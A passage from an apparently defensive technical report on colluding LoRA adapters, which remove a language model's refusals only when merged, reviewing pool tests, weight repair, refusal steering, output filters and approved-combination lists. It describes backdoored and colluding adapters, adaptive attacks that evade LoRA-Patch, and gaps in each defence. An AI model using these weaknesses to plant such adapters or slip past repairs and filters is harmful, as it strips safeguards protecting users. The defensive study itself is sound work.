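If a harmful pool of six adapters contains one colluding pair, the hub can identify the pair with six more tests. It removes each adapter in turn and tests the remaining five. The harm disappears only when one of the colluding adapters is missing. The same method works for a colluding set of three.

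A harder problem is that the harm may not show up in the pool at all. In *LoRango*'s image generator, matched pairs still worked 87 to 99 percent of the time with four unrelated adapters loaded, making a pool of six. Nobody has published the same test for a language model. Some evidence also points the other way. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes experiments on four model architectures in which merging several poisoned models weakened the poisoning, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data.

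The merging method probably matters a great deal, because summing adapters keeps each at full strength, while averaging six reduces each to a sixth of its strength. Li and colleagues' altered Llama 3 pair was already much less harmful at a weight of 0.4, so a test of an averaged pool could easily miss a colluding pair.

Full strength also has a disadvantage, because merging many adapters can damage a model even without collusion. In *Audit Before You Merge*, a full-strength merge of four clean adapters cut the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. Halving all four weights raised it to 56.1 percent and almost fully restored the mathematics score. But the simple threshold and product models of collusion both predict that refusals return at half strength, so a hub that lowered the weights to avoid false alarms might miss colluding pairs.

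Ordinary adapters can also weaken refusal. Ding's coding adapter raised the ASR of Llama3-8B by 10.4 points. If six adapters each did as much damage and the effects simply added, the pool would have an ASR of

5.6 + 6 × 10.4 = 68.0 percent

which is higher than the colluding pair's 60.5 percent. The opposite error is possible too. Ding's mathematics adapter reversed the coding adapter's damage, and another adapter in a pool might restore refusal in the same way and conceal a colluding pair. A badly damaged model might also produce nonsense that no judge would call harmful. The hub should treat such a pool as untested, not safe.

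Pooling is therefore unproven for language models. Researchers could test it by hiding a known colluding pair in pools of ordinary adapters and counting misses and false alarms. Pooling isn't worth the trouble for a company with 20 adapters, which can test every pair separately in an afternoon.

### Repairing the weights

Instead of rejecting a bad combination, an operator could try to remove the harmful part of its weight changes. Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and CSULoRA all do this by estimating which changes are safe. They subtract the weights of the model before safety training from its weights afterwards:

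V = W(after safety training) − W(before safety training)

The methods treat the directions that V uses as the safe ones. Djuhera and colleagues set out the formulas for Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE. For a weight change D in one layer, both compute

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖ and score = cos(D, C·D)

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C·D keeps only the part of D along V's directions. The score is near 1 if D mostly lies along them and 0 if D is at right angles to them. When the score is below a chosen threshold, the methods replace D:

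```
Safe LoRA:    D  becomes  C·D
SafeMERGE:    D  becomes  a·D + (1 − a)·Ds
```

Ds is the change in the same layer of an adapter trained for safety, and a is a number between 0 and 1.

Applying such a repair to each adapter separately can miss a problem that exists only in their sum, because Safe LoRA projects only the changes that score below a threshold. Without the threshold, projecting each adapter separately would give the same result as projecting their sum, since C·(D1 + D2) equals C·D1 + C·D2. In the earlier weight-scan example, where [1 0] is the safe direction, [3 4] and [−3 4] each score 0.6, but their sum, [0 8], scores 0. With a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA would leave both adapters alone, and the merged model would receive all of [0 8]. If the operator applied Safe LoRA to the sum, it would remove the change completely.

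Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced the threshold with gradual shrinking. Their method leaves the part of a change inside the estimated safe subspace untouched and multiplies each other part by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E / (E_in + 0.05·E_total)

E is the sum of the squared entries in the part being shrunk, E_in is the same sum for the part inside the subspace, and E_total is the sum for the whole change. The order of repairing and merging matters here as well:

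| Order | Change in the merged model |
|---|---|
| Merge without repair | [0 8] |
| Repair each adapter, then merge | [0 3.12] |
| Merge, then repair the sum | [0 0.38] |

Each adapter alone has a large safe part, so the method shrinks the rest only from 4 to 1.56. The safe parts cancel when the adapters are added together, so the method shrinks what remains much more when applied to the sum. The sum should include the merging weights that the operator will use. It can have twice the rank of either adapter, so storing the repaired result as an adapter of the original rank could discard some of it.

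Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on single adapters that they had trained on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones:

| Model and measure | Base model | Unrepaired adapter | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ASR | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, following instructions | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, ASR | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
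| Gemma-3-4B-it, following instructions | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than the base model and preserved much or all of what they had learned from the adapter. The safety figures come from a keyword search for refusals in the models' replies to AdvBench prompts. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that this search can't determine whether a reply is harmful.

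Safe LoRA repaired Gemma but had no effect on Llama. Its threshold may explain this. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default of 0.5, while Djuhera and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9 and kept the one that best balanced safety and usefulness. For their Llama-2-7B-Chat model, fine-tuned on telecommunications data, Safe LoRA then cut unsafe replies on one test from 36.7 to 10.2 percent, and SafeMERGE cut them to 6.9 percent. Accuracy on telecommunications questions fell from 38.7 percent to 37.3 percent with Safe LoRA and 38.5 percent with SafeMERGE. Because Djuhera and colleagues chose the best setting, these results are closer to a best case, and a user who repairs an unfamiliar combination would have to tune the threshold again.

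Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and SafeMERGE all need the model's weights from before safety training, which developers of open models often publish. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA need no further training, but SafeMERGE also needs a safe adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues trained on 1,000 safety examples.

No published work tests any of the three as a repair for colluding adapters, and there is reason to doubt that they would always work. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so a change of −V, which would undo safety training completely, lies along the directions that these methods treat as safe. They would therefore tend to preserve it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the subspace only a proxy for safety and say that their method gives no formal guarantee. An operator who repairs a merged model should therefore test it again before using it.

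### Merging with safety data

Another approach is to choose the merging weights so that the merged model stays safe. Hammoud and colleagues proposed including safety examples in the data used to choose these weights. Li and colleagues tried this method on the models altered by TrojanMerge, but it failed to produce a useful merge. It gave one model a weight of nearly 1 and the other a weight of nearly 0, so the result was essentially one of the two original models.

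Li and colleagues present this as evidence that their attack resists safety-aware merging, but they don't report how often the resulting model answered harmfully. A weight of 1 on one altered model would leave the user with just that model. On their own, the six altered models answered 3 to 29 percent of AdvBench requests harmfully, compared with 72 to 85 percent for the merged pairs. The merging method therefore failed to combine the models' skills but probably avoided most of the harm.

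An operator could treat such a lopsided result as a warning that the models don't combine safely. The result would not prove an attack, since ordinary models can also combine badly. The method needs safety data and a new search for every combination, so it is practical for one planned merge but not for a hub. Nobody has published a test of the method on colluding adapters.

### Steering a model back towards refusal

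*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's internal state while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The method was designed for single adapters with backdoors. At each layer, it takes the difference between the average internal state on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones as a refusal direction. It does this for both the trusted base model and the model with the suspect adapter.

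The method then adds a fixed correction to the internal state h in the last eight layers:

h becomes h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the other model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. Building the correction took about 15 seconds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and needed no retraining.

Huo and colleagues tested it on three models, with adapters for school mathematics that contained five kinds of backdoor. The ASR is the average share of harmful requests with the trigger that produced the output the attacker wanted:

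| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Mathematics accuracy before | Mathematics accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The correction roughly halved the attack success rate in the two Llama models, but a model that still fails on 39 percent of triggered requests is hardly safe. With adapters trained on commonsense questions, the attack success rate for Mistral-7B fell only from 78.6 to 71.1 percent. The choice of layers was also critical. When Huo and colleagues applied the correction to every layer, the model got no mathematics problems right, and the attack success rate rose to 100 percent.

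An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's. The defence then reduced the attack success rate by a relative average of 21.5 percent, down from 55.6 percent.

Nobody has published a test of LoRA-Patch on colluding adapters. Its correction pushes the model towards refusal in general, so it may work better against colluding adapters, which remove refusal in general, than against backdoors. The operator would have to measure the refusal direction with the whole combination loaded, since each colluding adapter alone leaves refusals intact. The correction is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so it could also increase the false refusal rate. Huo and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks but not false refusals.

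Comparing refusal directions might be useful even without the correction. It is unknown whether merging a colluding pair moves the direction much further than either adapter does alone. If it does, an operator could look for that movement without generating or judging any replies. At 15 seconds per combination, checking 190 pairs would take about 48 minutes.

### Adapters that resist merging

Some researchers want to stop people from merging certain models, mainly to protect the owner's rights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, train adapters that work at their intended strength but perform badly at other strengths. Many merging methods change an adapter's strength. Averaging three adapters, for example, reduces each to a third of its strength, and the protected adapter then makes the merged model perform badly.

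Protecting an adapter has little effect on its accuracy when someone uses it alone. Across eight image-recognition tasks, protected adapters for one model had an average accuracy of 88.1 percent, the same as unprotected ones. For a larger model, protected adapters averaged 93.7 percent and unprotected ones 92.4 percent. The method requires extra computation during training.

This protection is a poor fit for colluding adapters. Ding used a plain sum with both weights at 1, which keeps each adapter at its intended strength, so the protection gives little reason to expect the merge to fail. More importantly, attackers make the colluding adapters and wouldn't add a protection that defeats their attack. An honest developer who protects an adapter stops others from merging it, but two colluding adapters can still be combined. A protected adapter in a pool test could also wreck the merged model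 and cause a false alarm.

Older protections rearrange a full model's weights so that the model behaves the same alone, but its weights no longer align with those of related models. Jang and colleagues point out that these methods need the full weights, so they do not suit files that contain only an adapter. The rearrangement can also be undone. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the public pretrained model as a guide to undo it. In one set of image-recognition tests, a protection called MergeLock cut the merged model's average accuracy from 67.2 to 5.1 percent, and their attack restored it to 66.4 percent. They also propose a stronger protection that defeats this attack.

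### Filtering replies while the model runs

An output filter is a separate model that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks the harmful ones. It works the same way whatever made the main model stop refusing, because the adapters do not change the filter's weights.

Ding did not test filters as a defence, but using LlamaGuard 3 as a judge amounts to a partial test, because people also use it as a filter. The table shows what it flagged with both colluding adapters loaded and HarmBench requests:

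| Model with both adapters | Flagged by LlamaGuard 3 | Harmful by the HarmBench classifier | Lowest possible share of those harmful replies that LlamaGuard 3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 90.4% | 47.8% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 68.6% | 93% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 60.5% | 84% |

The last column follows from the other two if both judges scored the same replies. For Llama3-8B, 60.5 percent of the replies were judged harmful, and LlamaGuard 3 left 9.6 percent of all replies unflagged. Even if every unflagged reply was harmful, it must have flagged harmful replies to at least 50.9 percent of the requests. With this filter, the user would have received harmful replies to at most 9.6 percent of the requests, down from 60.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the unmodified model without a filter.

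These figures may be optimistic because Ding's adapters weren't designed to get past a filter. An attacker who expected a filter might try to produce harmful answers in a form it doesn't recognise. The filter can also be too strict. Even without adapters, LlamaGuard 3 flagged many more replies than the HarmBench classifier did. The HarmBench requests are all harmful, so this doesn't show how often a filter would block a reply to an ordinary user. An operator should measure this on harmless requests before turning the filter on.

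The main drawback is having to run a second model on every reply. LlamaGuard 3 has a version with 8 billion weights, about as many as the largest model Ding tested. The filter must also check each reply, whole or in pieces, before the user sees it, which can cause a delay.

A filter can also help the operator notice a problem that the offline test missed, if blocked replies rise suddenly after someone adds an adapter. This makes it a good second layer of protection, but it does not replace testing the merged model.

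### Records of origin and approved combinations

Tests protect users only if the operator runs the same combination that passed. The safest arrangement is a list of approved combinations, with a server that refuses to load anything else. Each entry should contain:

- the exact version of the base model
- a fingerprint of each adapter file, computed from its contents, and where the file came from
- the merging method and weights
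- the test results, the judges and the date

The fingerprint prevents someone from replacing an approved adapter with a different file under the same name. A server that merges adapters on request has to check the list at each request, and it must not treat a pair as approved because each adapter was approved separately. Looking up an entry takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in the testing behind it. The list keeps untested combinations away from users but doesn't itself detect collusion.

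Adapter records are often poor at present. *Audit Before You Merge* sampled 80 public adapters and checked whether each one's listed base model was exactly right and whether its weight changes were large enough to have an effect. Only six passed. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3, and another was so weak that it had essentially no effect. Including adapters that failed the checks in a merge roughly doubled the loss of mathematics accuracy.

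Colluding adapters would pass both checks if their maker trained them carefully on the right base model. The study calls its checks necessary but not sufficient, and treats harmful adapters as a separate problem. The checks are still worth running before a safety test, because an adapter trained for the wrong base model can make the results very hard to interpret.

An operator can also use records of where adapters came from to help choose which combinations to test first, such as two adapters from the same account, though an attacker could use separate accounts.

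*Compress then Merge* (2026), which describes a way to turn several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour back to the people who supplied the adapters. An operator should therefore keep the original adapter files after merging, in case a harmful answer later needs investigating.
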